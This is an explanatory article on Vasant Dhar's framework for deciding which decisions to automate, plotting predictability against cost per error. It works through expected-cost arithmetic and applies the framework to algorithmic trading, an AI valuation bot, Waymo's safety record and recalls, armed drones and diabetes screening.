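# Vasant Dhar's framework for when to trust machines with decisions

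## The 2016 article and its map of decisions

The Decision Automation Map, or DA-MAP, is a chart for sorting decisions into those that machines can make and those that people should keep. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, published it in the May 2016 Harvard Business Review article *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*. By "robots" Dhar meant any algorithm that learns from data and makes decisions, which includes both spam filters and driverless cars. One axis shows how predictable the outcome of a decision is, and the other shows how serious a mistake would be. A rising line separates the decisions for machines from those for people.

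Dhar told the Wall Street Journal's podcast "Free Expression" in December 2025 that he came to artificial intelligence in 1979 through medical diagnosis. In the 1990s he went to Wall Street to predict markets from data, and he later founded SCT Capital Management, a New York hedge fund based on machine learning. The article draws on 25 years of building prediction systems with collaborators in finance, healthcare, education and sports. Dhar was surprised, given the stakes, that nobody had a framework for choosing which decisions to delegate. Companies were automating anyway, and he told Risk Management Magazine, in an interview that NYU Stern excerpted, that most of their efforts were "pretty ad hoc".

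### Two axes

The horizontal axis is predictability, meaning how much better than random the best current systems do at a decision. A coin toss sits at the far left because no system can beat chance at it. Dhar places long-term investing next because people typically do no better than random at it, and economic theory gives them no grounds to expect more. Predictability rises a little over shorter horizons, so short-term trading lies somewhat further right, followed by high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Credit card fraud detection and spam filtering are more predictable still, although the systems of 2016 produced many false positives (false alarms) and false negatives (missed cases). Dhar puts driverless cars at the far right because the physics of driving is well understood.

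A program can be accurate without predicting better than random. If one card payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a program that approves every payment is right 99.9% of the time but has no predictive skill.

The position of driverless cars does not quite fit the definition of predictability, which is supposed to describe the best systems of the day. Dhar instead argues that driving is a well-structured problem and that machines "can still learn to drive much more safely than humans can, on average", which is a claim about what the technology could achieve. On a strict reading of the axis, the cars of 2016 would have been further left.

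Dhar calls this axis alone an incomplete guide. It would mean automating the predictable decisions and leaving the rest to people. On "Free Expression" he recalled asking himself, years earlier, why he would trust an algorithm with his money but hesitated to trust one with his health or with driving a car. Markets are far less predictable than roads, so by predictability alone he should have done the opposite. His answer was the cost of error. A trader with diversified bets can afford to lose almost half of them, while a driver may get only one serious mistake.

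The vertical axis is cost per error, the harm done by one wrong decision, in money or another unit of value. It separates decisions that are similar on the first axis. Spam filtering and driving are both fairly predictable, but a driving error can kill someone, while a spam filter's errors do little harm. Designers tune the filter to let legitimate mail through, which leaves a little junk in the inbox. Errors in online advertising also have a low cost. *Data Science Visionary Convinces on Transformative Power of Artificial Intelligence*, from the financial software company Numerix, describes an October 2017 talk in which Dhar placed all three kinds of trading in the corner where predictability and cost per error are both low.

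Fighter drones are towards the right of the map, and their errors can do serious harm. Dhar's example is a drone that bombs a hospital instead of a munitions depot. He still separates drones from cars, because people tolerate more error in war than on a suburban road and because a drone spares a pilot the danger of flying over enemy territory. The second reason is a benefit of using the machine, and the map has no axis for benefits.

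In diabetes prediction, a false negative can lead to the loss of a limb, while a false positive leads to unnecessary tests or medication. Dhar judged that even the best systems of 2016 made too many errors of both kinds to work without a doctor.

### What moves a decision

A decision's position on the map can change. More data and better algorithms move it to the right. Dhar expected genomic and other personal data to move diabetes prediction a long way, perhaps far enough to produce "trustworthy robotic healthcare professionals". Heavier regulation moves a decision up by raising the cost of an error, and lighter regulation or reduced liability moves it down. A change in social norms, such as a loss of public support for drone warfare, would also move decisions along this vertical axis.

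Dhar imagined driverless cars moving along both axes. The cars would improve, people would get used to them, and laws limiting liability would allow an insurance market to form, which would bring down the cost of error.

The effect of that last step depends on whose cost the vertical axis measures. A cap on liability lowers what the manufacturer pays after a crash but does not reduce the pedestrian's injuries. It therefore moves the decision down if the axis measures the operator's bill, but not if it measures total harm. Dhar allows the cost to be "monetary or other utility units" and does not say whose cost it is. This hardly matters for a hedge fund that trades its own money, but it may determine whether to trust a machine to drive a car on a public road.

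### The automation frontier

The line across the map is the automation frontier. Decisions below it can go to machines, and those above it stay with people. It slopes upward because, in Dhar's words, "a higher cost per error requires a higher level of predictability for automation". High-frequency trading and online advertising were already below it in 2016, and diabetes prediction was above it.

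Dhar draws a straight and a convex version of the frontier (the convex one gets steeper towards the right), and he calls the convex one more stringent. He does not explain why, but a convex curve lies below a straight line that joins the same two end points, so less of the map is beneath it and fewer decisions qualify. A decision of middling predictability might qualify with the straight frontier but not with the convex one.

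Which version is right? Dhar gives no formula, so the arithmetic from here on is a reconstruction and not his. Let e be the machine's error rate, C the cost of one error, and B the amount that automation saves on each decision, in wages, time or extra volume. The machine's mistakes then cost e × C per decision on average, and automation pays when

e × C < B.

The article gives some support for B. Dhar says high-frequency trading and online advertising have been automated because error costs are low relative to the benefits of reliable decisions on a large scale. He is comparing costs with benefits, even though only the costs appear on the chart.

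The frontier is the set of points where the two sides are equal:

C = B / e.

If automation saves $1 per decision, a machine that errs half the time can take on decisions whose errors cost up to $2. That limit rises to $10 at an error rate of 10%, $100 at 1%, and $1,000 at 0.1%. The line is convex because the limit rises faster as errors become rarer. This supports the stricter of Dhar's two versions.

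Drawing the map's boundary as a straight line would be an expensive mistake. With accuracy on the horizontal axis, a straight line from the point for 50% errors ($2) to the point for 1% errors ($100) would allow a cost of $82 per error at a 10% error rate, where the true limit is $10. Someone who relied on it might automate a decision with a 10% error rate and a $50 cost per error, and would lose $5 in mistakes for every $1 saved.

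Two examples with invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a machine that sorts a company's customer emails misroutes 5% of them, each misrouted email costs $4 of staff time, and automation saves 50 cents per email. The expected cost of errors is 0.05 × $4, or 20 cents per email, so the machine should sort the mail. Suppose another machine reads medical scans and errs on 2% of them, an error costs $20,000 on average, and automation saves $50 per scan. The expected cost of errors is $400 per scan, eight times the saving, so doctors should keep reading the scans. The scan reader is more accurate than the email sorter, but it would need an error rate below 0.25% to cross the frontier, while the email sorter could misroute 12% of emails and still save money.

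The two cases also have different savings, and each value of B gives a different frontier, so a single line on the map cannot represent both. Measuring the cost of an error in multiples of the saving solves this problem. The vertical axis becomes C / B, and one curve, 1 / e, applies to every decision.

False positives and false negatives rarely cost the same, so the expected cost of errors is found by multiplying the rate of each kind by its cost and adding the results. Suppose a diabetes test misses a real case in 1% of the patients it screens, at $50,000 each, and raises a false alarm in 10%, at $200 each. Its errors cost $500 plus $20, or $520 per patient. If its designers make it more sensitive, so that misses fall to 0.2% and false alarms rise to 30%, the errors cost $100 plus $60, or $160 per patient. The total cost falls by more than two-thirds even though the test makes nearly three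 times as many errors. If automation saves $200 per patient, this adjustment alone moves the test across the frontier, without new data or a better algorithm. The map doesn't show this trade-off because a single point averages both kinds of error.

### The human baseline

The rule e × C < B treats the people whom the machine would replace as if they never made a mistake. They do, of course. Call their error rate h. This is the human baseline: the error rate of the people who would otherwise make the decision. Leaving the decision with them costs h × C in errors, plus the saving B that the company forgoes. The machine is the cheaper choice when e × C is less than h × C + B, or

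(e − h) × C < B.

The scan reader discussed earlier errs on 2% of scans, and each error costs $20,000. If doctors err on 1%, using the machine saves $50 per scan but adds an average of $200 in mistakes, so the doctors should keep the job. If doctors err on 3%, the machine saves the $50 and also prevents an average of $200 in mistakes per scan, so it should take over. The right choice depends on the doctors' error rate, even though the machine and its position on Dhar's map are the same in both cases.

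When the machine errs less often than people, e − h is negative and the inequality holds however large C is. A high cost per error then becomes a reason to use the machine. If each error on a scan cost $2 million, an advantage of one percentage point would be worth $20,000 per scan. The frontier becomes C = B / (e − h), which rises without limit as the machine's error rate falls toward the human one, and every decision to the right of that point should go to the machine.

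This is a large departure from the 2016 map, which does not plot how machines compare with people. Predictability on that map compares a machine with chance. A system may do much better than chance and still do worse than a competent professional, or barely beat chance and still do better than everyone in the business. Dhar does say in the text that driverless cars can learn to be safer than human drivers on average, and that people do no better than random at long-term investing, but neither remark affects where he draws the frontier. A driverless car with half the accident rate of human drivers could still sit above the frontier, because its errors can be fatal.

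The baseline assumes that a machine's error is as bad as a person's, which the public may not accept. It also requires a measurement of h, ideally on the same cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a formal version that uses such data. Its algorithm scores the trials of an experiment twice, first as if the human's decision always stood and then as if the AI's always did, and takes the higher total as the baseline. Few organisations thinking of automating a decision have such well-organised records.

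### Edge cases

Dhar suggested that the biggest challenge for machines that learn from data might be the edge case, a situation that a system encounters for the first time and in which its behaviour is uncertain. His example was an obstacle that led one of Google's driverless cars into a minor accident. People extend their common sense to strange situations, but nobody can be sure what a machine has learned or what it will do, and the outcome "could be much worse". Dhar argued that the greater this uncertainty, the less willing people will be to prefer the machine to "good old evolution, intuition and common sense".

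The article gives this warning after presenting the map, which does not account for edge cases. An error rate is calculated from past cases, which by definition do not include edge cases. Even very rare edge cases can have a large effect. Suppose that engineers improve the scan reader until it errs on only 0.1% of scans. Its errors now cost $20 per scan against a saving of $50, so it qualifies even if doctors never err. Then suppose that one scan in 100,000 is of a kind new to the machine and leads to a failure that costs $10 million, perhaps because the machine repeats the same mistake across a whole hospital before anyone notices. That adds $100 per scan, so the machine no longer qualifies. A trial on 5,000 scans would most likely contain no such case.

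Edge cases also weaken the conclusion that the machine errs less than people, because that conclusion covers only the situations in which somebody has compared the two. If people cope better than machines with unfamiliar situations, as Dhar supposed, the machine's advantage in use is smaller than its advantage on ordinary cases. It is hard to know in advance how much smaller.

### From the DA-MAP to the trust heatmap

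Dhar later renamed the map. In February 2018 he presented it as a "trust matrix" in a TEDx talk at Hamilton College, *When Should We Trust Machines?*. TED's listing of the talk gives the matrix's two elements as how often machines make mistakes and what those mistakes cost, with examples from investing, sport, driverless cars and social media. By September of that year it had become the "trust heatmap". The University of Delaware's notice for a seminar by Dhar, *When Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), uses that name. So does his book *Thinking With Machines*, published by Wiley in November 2025, which has a chapter on when to trust AI.

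The 2025 heatmap has the same axes. Predictability runs from totally random to a sure thing, and the cost of error runs from nil to very high, according to a review of the book in Acronym's newsletter *BTS*. The NYU Center for Data Science was already using "random" and "sure thing" for the ends of the first axis when the map was less than a year old. The heatmap also keeps the automation frontier. The book's account of trust is close to the arithmetic above. Dhar writes that trusting an algorithm means deciding that its errors are improbable enough to make their cost tolerable, or that their cost is low enough to make a higher error rate acceptable.

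The order of the examples has held up too. On "Free Expression", Dhar put the accuracy of predictions at no better than 52 or 53% in financial markets, perhaps 75 to 80% in healthcare, and 99.999999% in driverless cars. These are rough figures from a conversation, and the last seems to describe how reliably a car recognises a lane or a tree, not how safely it drives.

In 2016 Dhar was helping managers, investors and regulators decide what to automate, whereas the later versions address when anyone, including a passenger or a patient, should trust a machine. The machines have also become harder to predict. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that a system built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can give different outputs for the same input, which people expect of each other but not of machines. Predictability on the 2016 map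 referred to the problem, such as whether a price, a disease or a road could be foreseen. The heatmap has no separate axis for how predictable the machine's own behaviour is.

It doesn't have one for the human baseline either. As in 2016, the comparison with people comes up in the discussion of driverless cars, but this time it is less favourable to the cars. According to Acronym's summary, they are not yet as good as humans at gathering information from their surroundings. Dhar adds that 2025 may come to be seen as the year the cars began to catch up.

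## Trading and investing: unpredictable decisions that machines already make

Financial markets are almost as unpredictable as a coin toss on Dhar's map, yet he let algorithms trade his own money. He explained this by the cost per error, since one losing trade does little harm to a diversified investor. He told Baker, the host of "Free Expression", that he would not accept the consequences of a missed cancer.

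In June 2015 Dhar published "Should You Trust Your Money to a Robot?" in *Big Data*, a journal he edited. He discussed the question that October with his colleague Scott Galloway. According to NYU Stern's summary of their talk, *Should You Trust Your Money to a Robot?* (2015), Dhar said the answer depends on how long the investor holds an investment. In a podcast written up by Gradient Flow, a data science site, he distinguished three holding periods: minutes to a day for high-frequency trading, days to weeks for the middle ground, and months to years for investing in the style of Warren Buffett.

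Fast trading suits machines because it involves many decisions and produces a lot of data to learn from. In long-term investing, Dhar thought the best people had more insight than any machine, though most investors did poorly. He told the NYU Center for Data Science that machines rely on past data and so cannot spot a one-of-a-kind opportunity, and that most people cannot either.

Dhar's own figures show that predictability rises little as the holding period shortens, a difference the 2016 article did not quantify. On "Free Expression" he said that his algorithms were right 50 to 54% of the time and that his win rate in high-frequency trading was 51 or 52%. His fastest trades were therefore no more accurate than the rest, and their advantage was that he could make so many of them.

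### How a small edge adds up

Suppose a machine makes independent bets, wins 52% of them, gains or loses $1 each time and pays no trading costs. It gains 0.52 − 0.48, or 4 cents, per bet on average. The standard deviation, which measures the typical swing around that average, is about $1 for a single bet. Over n bets the two grow at different speeds:

expected gain = 0.04 × n

standard deviation ≈ √n

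After 1,000 bets, the expected gain is $40 and the standard deviation is about $32, so the chance of being ahead is about 89%. After 10,000 bets, the expected gain is $400 and the standard deviation is $100, and the chance of not being ahead is about one in 30,000. A machine that trades 1,000 times a day makes 10,000 bets in ten days, while an investor who buys 20 companies a year would need 500 years.

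Dhar compares this with tennis. Roger Federer won about 54% of the points he played and 80% of his matches, because a small advantage on each point accumulates over a match. Boris Becker did almost as well with 52% of the points, which Dhar attributes to his winning the important ones.

Becker's record also shows why the size of each win matters. In an interview with The Motley Fool, Dhar said that a 54% success rate is good enough to manage money if wins and losses are the same size. At 50%, the bottom of his range, an algorithm makes money only if its average win is larger than its average loss.

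Trading costs can remove the edge. If each $1 bet costs 3 cents to place, only 1 cent of expected gain remains, and the chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets falls to 84%. At 5 cents, the chance is 16% and falls further with more bets. Dhar gave amateurs the same warning in Sincere's *My Interview with AI Expert, Author, and Professor Vasant Dhar*, saying that without a real system "the more you trade the faster you will lose".

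Dhar writes in *Machine Learning Won't Crack the Stock Market* that the better a program performs, the less money it can handle. One reason is that large orders push prices against whoever places them.

The number of bets also determines how soon anyone can tell skill from luck. It takes roughly 2,500 bets to distinguish a 52% win rate from a coin toss with reasonable confidence. The fast machine makes that many in less than three days, while the investor with 20 purchases a year would need 125 years. This supports Dhar's remark, reported by Numerix, that a good robot may be easier to find than a good human investor, provided there is enough performance data.

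### Linked errors

The calculation depends on the bets being independent. Real trades often win or lose together, for instance when a central bank surprises the whole market. If ρ is the correlation between any two of the $1 bets, the standard deviation of the total becomes approximately

√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

If the bets have a correlation of even 0.01 with one another, the expected gain after 10,000 bets is still $400, but the standard deviation rises from $100 to about $1,000, and the chance of being ahead drops from near certainty to about 65%. Making more bets hardly improves that chance. Dhar's condition that his bets be diversified therefore matters as much as his accuracy.

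Software can repeat one mistake at high speed, which links errors more tightly than any market event can. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million this way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the causes in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had written new code for the system that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and that server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function, so orders meant for the new code activated the old function on that server. The old function had been built to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not tested the function again. As a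 result, the server kept buying and selling after customers' orders had been filled.

The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

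Knight's loss comes to about $115 per trade, $2.2 million per customer order, or $170,000 per second. The map requires a cost for one wrong decision, but at Knight a single mistake in installing software led to millions of wrong trades. The low average cost per trade does not reflect this, so the more useful figure is the most that a machine can lose before something stops it.

A working limit would have helped, but better predictions would not have, because the system only carried out orders and did not need to forecast prices. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could halt trading. Its computers had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise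 manageable error into an extreme event".

Errors can also be linked across firms. Dhar told Sincere that if everyone trusted the same AI and acted on the same signal, this herding could make market shocks larger, although he thought markets were "not even close" to that point. A fund's portfolio might then look diversified even though thousands of other funds held the same bets.

### DBOT and long-term investing

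Long-term investing involves few bets and slow feedback, and the 2016 article rated its predictability as close to random. In 2015 Dhar agreed with Galloway that private equity and venture capital were safe from machines. By December 2025 he was no longer sure, partly because of a system he had helped build.

*DBOT* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2025) presents a set of AI agents that value companies in the style of Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at NYU who has published thousands of valuations. Dhar and Sedoc argue that long-term investing had been hard to automate because nobody could write down its rules and there was too little data for a machine to learn them. Language models and Damodaran's public writings offered a way around both problems.

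A general chatbot was too inconsistent to rely on for investment advice. In early November 2024, Dhar and Sedoc asked ChatGPT whether it would buy the S&P 500 index, Microsoft, Google, the Chinese carmaker BYD and the chipmaker Nvidia with a one-year horizon, and required a yes or no for each. It said yes to all except Nvidia. Minutes later they asked essentially the same question without requiring a yes or no. ChatGPT listed pros and cons, and when they pressed it for a decision, it reversed its advice on Nvidia and BYD.

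This makes it hard to test a chatbot on historical data, because the result may hold for only one wording of the question. However, the paper describes a single exchange, so it does not show how often answers flip. It also does not separate the effect of the wording from the random variation in a chatbot's answers to the same wording.

Dhar and Sedoc next trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on Damodaran's blog. The model learned his style but not his analysis. They then divided the work among specialised agents and gave them Damodaran's spreadsheet, which forecasts the cash a company will generate and converts it into a value today. Its main inputs are revenue growth, operating margin (the share of sales left after operating costs), the cost of capital, and the sales each dollar of investment brings in.

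DBOT first calculates a value from the company's accounts. Its agents then revise the inputs using the market price, alternative scenarios, analysts' forecasts, similar companies and the news. After that, a language model selects the next agent to call based on the gap between DBOT's value and the market price. Once the value settles, one agent writes a report and another checks it. The process takes a few minutes. Because it uses the market price, the estimate partly depends on the market it is supposed to check.

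In its report of November 4, 2024, DBOT valued BYD at $420 a share when the market price was $253.60, which amounted to advice to buy. Dhar and Sedoc say that DBOT's valuations stayed stable over a month in which the tone of its reports became more cautious, and that they found no errors in this report. But the report gives BYD's 2023 revenue as 662.6 billion yuan in one place and labels a similar number as dollars in another, although a dollar was worth about seven yuan. The valuation is unreliable until someone resolves this currency discrepancy.

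About 89% of the value DBOT gave to BYD's business comes from after the first ten years. When DBOT tested its estimate by varying revenue growth from 5 to 12% and operating margins from 6 to 8%, the value moved only between $417 and $468. The lowest margin it tried was above the 5.88% DBOT reported for 2023.

In *The AI Bogeyman is coming*, Damodaran recalls that Dhar first proposed comparing the bot's valuations with those of his best students. For the paper, Damodaran reviewed the BYD report himself and found it "for the most part, well done", if too long, but he was better than the bot at questioning the assumptions. He would have started with three questions that the report did not develop: whether the switch to electric cars would go as smoothly as predicted, what role the Chinese government would play, and whether BYD would end up confined to cheaper cars, which would squeeze its margins.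 Dhar and Sedoc call these "framing questions". They acknowledge that DBOT could not produce a comparable set and expected an expert to supply them for the foreseeable future.

A later DBOT valuation was further from Damodaran's. Dhar told Sincere that the bot valued the rocket company SpaceX at roughly $600 billion, while Damodaran valued it at about $1.2 trillion and the company's stock market debut put it at $1.77 trillion. Dhar said the bot had found too much uncertainty in SpaceX's AI business, whereas Damodaran took the company's numbers more at face value. DBOT's figure was about half of Damodaran's, which is a large error if the bot is meant to reproduce his judgement. It may still prove the better estimate of what SpaceX is worth, but only the company's later performance can show that.

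### Copying an analyst and predicting returns

A machine can match an expert's reasoning without being able to predict returns, and only the ability to predict returns moves long-term investing to the right on Dhar's map. The DBOT paper says the system can be tested on historical data but reports no such test. Its only evidence on returns comes from one stock, BYD, whose shares it says had risen considerably since the report.

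In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) trained a model on the behaviour of US mutual fund managers from 1990 to 2023. It correctly predicted whether a manager would buy, sell or hold in 71% of cases, which beat always guessing the most common action. Yet the managers who were easiest to predict did worse than their peers over the following year, and those who were hardest to predict did better, with a gap of 0.79 percentage points. Stocks in which managers' trades were hardest to predict also beat those in which they were easiest to predict, by an annualised 4.24 percentage points in the next quarter. Apparently, the part of a manager's work that was easiest for a machine to copy earned the least. Damodaran's methods may be different, but a faithful copy of them would still need its own record of returns.

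Tests of AI investors' returns have been discouraging. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two trading agents based on language models, FinMem and FinAgent, whose published successes came from about six months of trading in a handful of stocks. Their test covered 2004 to 2024 and included companies that had since left the stock market. On randomly selected stocks, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem. FinAgent beat buy-and-hold on stocks with strong recent gains, by 14.0% to 9.9%, but its excess return was not statistically significant once Li and colleagues adjusted for market risk.

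These agents used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, which newer models have since surpassed, and they decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold. The results are therefore weak evidence about a system that values companies and holds their shares for years. They are still a reason for caution about testing DBOT on past data. A language model may have learned during training how a company's shares later performed, which would inflate its results. FinMem and FinAgent may have had this advantage and still did poorly.

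DBOT can be useful without predicting returns, because it makes analysis much cheaper. Dhar says that Damodaran might publish one or two valuations a month, while the bot can value every company in the S&P 500 in one run. In terms of the automation frontier, this increases the saving B without changing the error rate. If people also pick long-term investments no better than at random, replacing them with a cheap machine loses little. But an index fund, which holds the whole market, is cheaper still and needs no valuations. Dhar recommends one to people who lack the time or interest to manage their own investments.

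## Driverless cars, armed drones and diabetes: decisions where errors are costly

Driverless cars are highly predictable, but their errors can kill, which puts them in the opposite corner of the map from trading. In the Harvard Business Review article, Dhar expected the cars to improve and the cost of their errors to fall.

The article's example of an edge case was almost certainly a collision in Mountain View, California, on February 14, 2016. One of Google's cars was about to turn right when it detected sandbags around a storm drain, according to DW. As it moved around them, it hit the side of a public bus. CBS News' *Google self-driving car hits public bus in California* reports that the car was traveling at 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph, and that no one was injured. Dhar contrasted failures like this with human common sense. Yet a test driver at the wheel was ready to take over and didn't,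 because he or she expected the bus to give way.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo did its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

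The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. Chance matters less for the 82% figure, which is based on about 183 crashes compared with 1,024 expected, but Waymo raised the human rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

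An outside study that included crashes without injuries found a smaller difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American car insurers, counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The difference ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4% more. The institute found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure.

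The institute had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. It can therefore include every company that files federal crash reports, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

Both studies use the average human driver as the baseline, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says it cannot make that comparison on the road because nobody records how many miles such drivers drive.

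Deaths are also missing as a separate category. About 1.1 to 1.4 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so 271 million miles of human driving would produce only three or four deaths. Waymo considers that too few for a meaningful comparison. But there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do on the city streets where it operates.

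### Failures that the averages hide

In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had instructions not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, Waymo said the new software and these instructions combined to cause a defect. After a car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, the software would classify the car as an obstruction, and the car would drive past the bus. All 3,067 vehicles had the defect. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

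School buses are common, and the earlier software had not caused this behaviour. The update made a routine situation an edge case for the entire fleet at once, much as one faulty installation did at Knight Capital.

Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether it had worked, because most of the known incidents came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

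Human error contributed to one of the later incidents. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers are evidently bad at avoiding this mistake too.

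Eleven days later, a Waymo struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, which led to two federal investigations. In the spring, Waymo issued a recall because its cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. NHTSA said the interim remedy was to restrict the cars further in bad weather and update their maps.

Waymo had the most trouble on freeways. It began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and by the following year it had issued one recall over construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the problem recurred when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. California barred the company from freeways starting November 11, 2026, and Waymo then suspended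 freeway driving nationwide.

The following week Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted 4,488 vehicles, the whole fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no remedy yet. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's hand signals until something briefly blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

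Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they would barely affect crash statistics. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so the 82% and 95% figures are not evidence that the cars are safe there.

### What 99.999999% could mean

On "Free Expression", Dhar put the accuracy of driverless cars at 99.999999%, which amounts to one error in 100 million. He did not specify what unit he was counting, so the figure can't be converted into errors per mile or per trip.

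The figure is about right if it means the share of miles driven without a serious crash. Waymo had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one every 90 million miles. Human drivers have one every 4.7 million miles, about 19 times Waymo's rate, yet they still score 99.99998%. If any injury counts as an error, Waymo's score drops to 99.99993%.

The figure more likely refers to recognising objects. If a car identifies 100 objects ten times a second, with one error in 100 million, it would misidentify an object about every 28 hours. A fleet of 4,488 cars on the road would make about 160 such errors an hour. Most would be harmless because the car identifies the objects again a tenth of a second later.

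Accuracy of this kind would not have prevented the failure behind the 2025 school-bus recall. The cars stopped for the buses but then drove on because of a bad rule about what to do next. The figure cannot be the share of all driving decisions that a car gets right, since nobody has counted those.

### What moved cars across the frontier

Better prediction accounts for most of driverless cars' progress. Dhar had expected insurance to lower the cost of each error, but the insurance data show fewer errors. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. On the automation frontier, the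 error rate (e) fell, while the cost per error (C) may not have changed.

California widened Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, when the company was already giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The state later adopted stricter rules for driverless car companies. They must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and, when ordered, clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

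Those million rides a month show that many passengers accept the cars. They are weaker evidence of acceptance by pedestrians and other drivers, who share the risk without choosing it.

In late 2026, the position of driverless cars on Dhar's map depends on where they drive. They are below the frontier on the streets of some cities. On freeways they crossed it in November 2025 and moved back above it a year later. California imposed the ban without waiting for an injury, which fits Dhar's prediction that uncertainty about edge cases would make people reluctant to trust a machine even if its average record is good.

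### Armed drones

Dhar separated fighter drones from cars partly because people tolerate more error in war. But the people who tolerate these errors are usually not the ones who die from them, so the argument again depends on whose losses the axis measures. His other point, that drones keep pilots out of danger, applies equally to a drone that a person flies from the ground, so it is not a reason to let software decide when to fire.

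Some critics would leave that decision to people however rarely machines err. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, asked in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives on average. The map cannot represent this objection, even if the cost of an error is set extremely high, because a higher cost favours the machine once it errs less often than a soldier. At a UN conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

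### Diabetes and the two kinds of error

In 2016, Dhar left diabetes prediction to doctors, though he expected genomic and other personal data to change that. Wrongly predicting diabetes and failing to predict it can have very different consequences, as a small example shows.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 10% of whom have diabetes. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it detects 80% of the people with diabetes, and a specificity of 80%, meaning it clears 80% of the people without it.

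| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people with diabetes | 80 found | 20 missed |
| 900 people without it | 180 false alarms | 720 cleared |

The test is right for 800 of 1,000 people, fewer than the 900 a program would get right by calling everyone healthy. Of the 260 people who test positive, fewer than a third have diabetes.

At the invented costs used earlier, $50,000 for a missed case and $200 for a false alarm, the 20 missed cases cost $1 million and the 180 false alarms cost $36,000. The average is $5,180 per error, although no single error costs close to that.

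The average cost per error also depends on how many of the people tested have diabetes. If only 2% of the 1,000 people had it, the same test would miss 4 cases and raise 196 false alarms. It would still make 200 errors and be 80% accurate, but that average would fall to $1,196. The test would therefore move far down Dhar's map, even though its accuracy, medicine and the law had not changed. To decide whether to rely on the test, a doctor needs to know both error rates, the cost of each kind of error and the share of patients who have diabetes.

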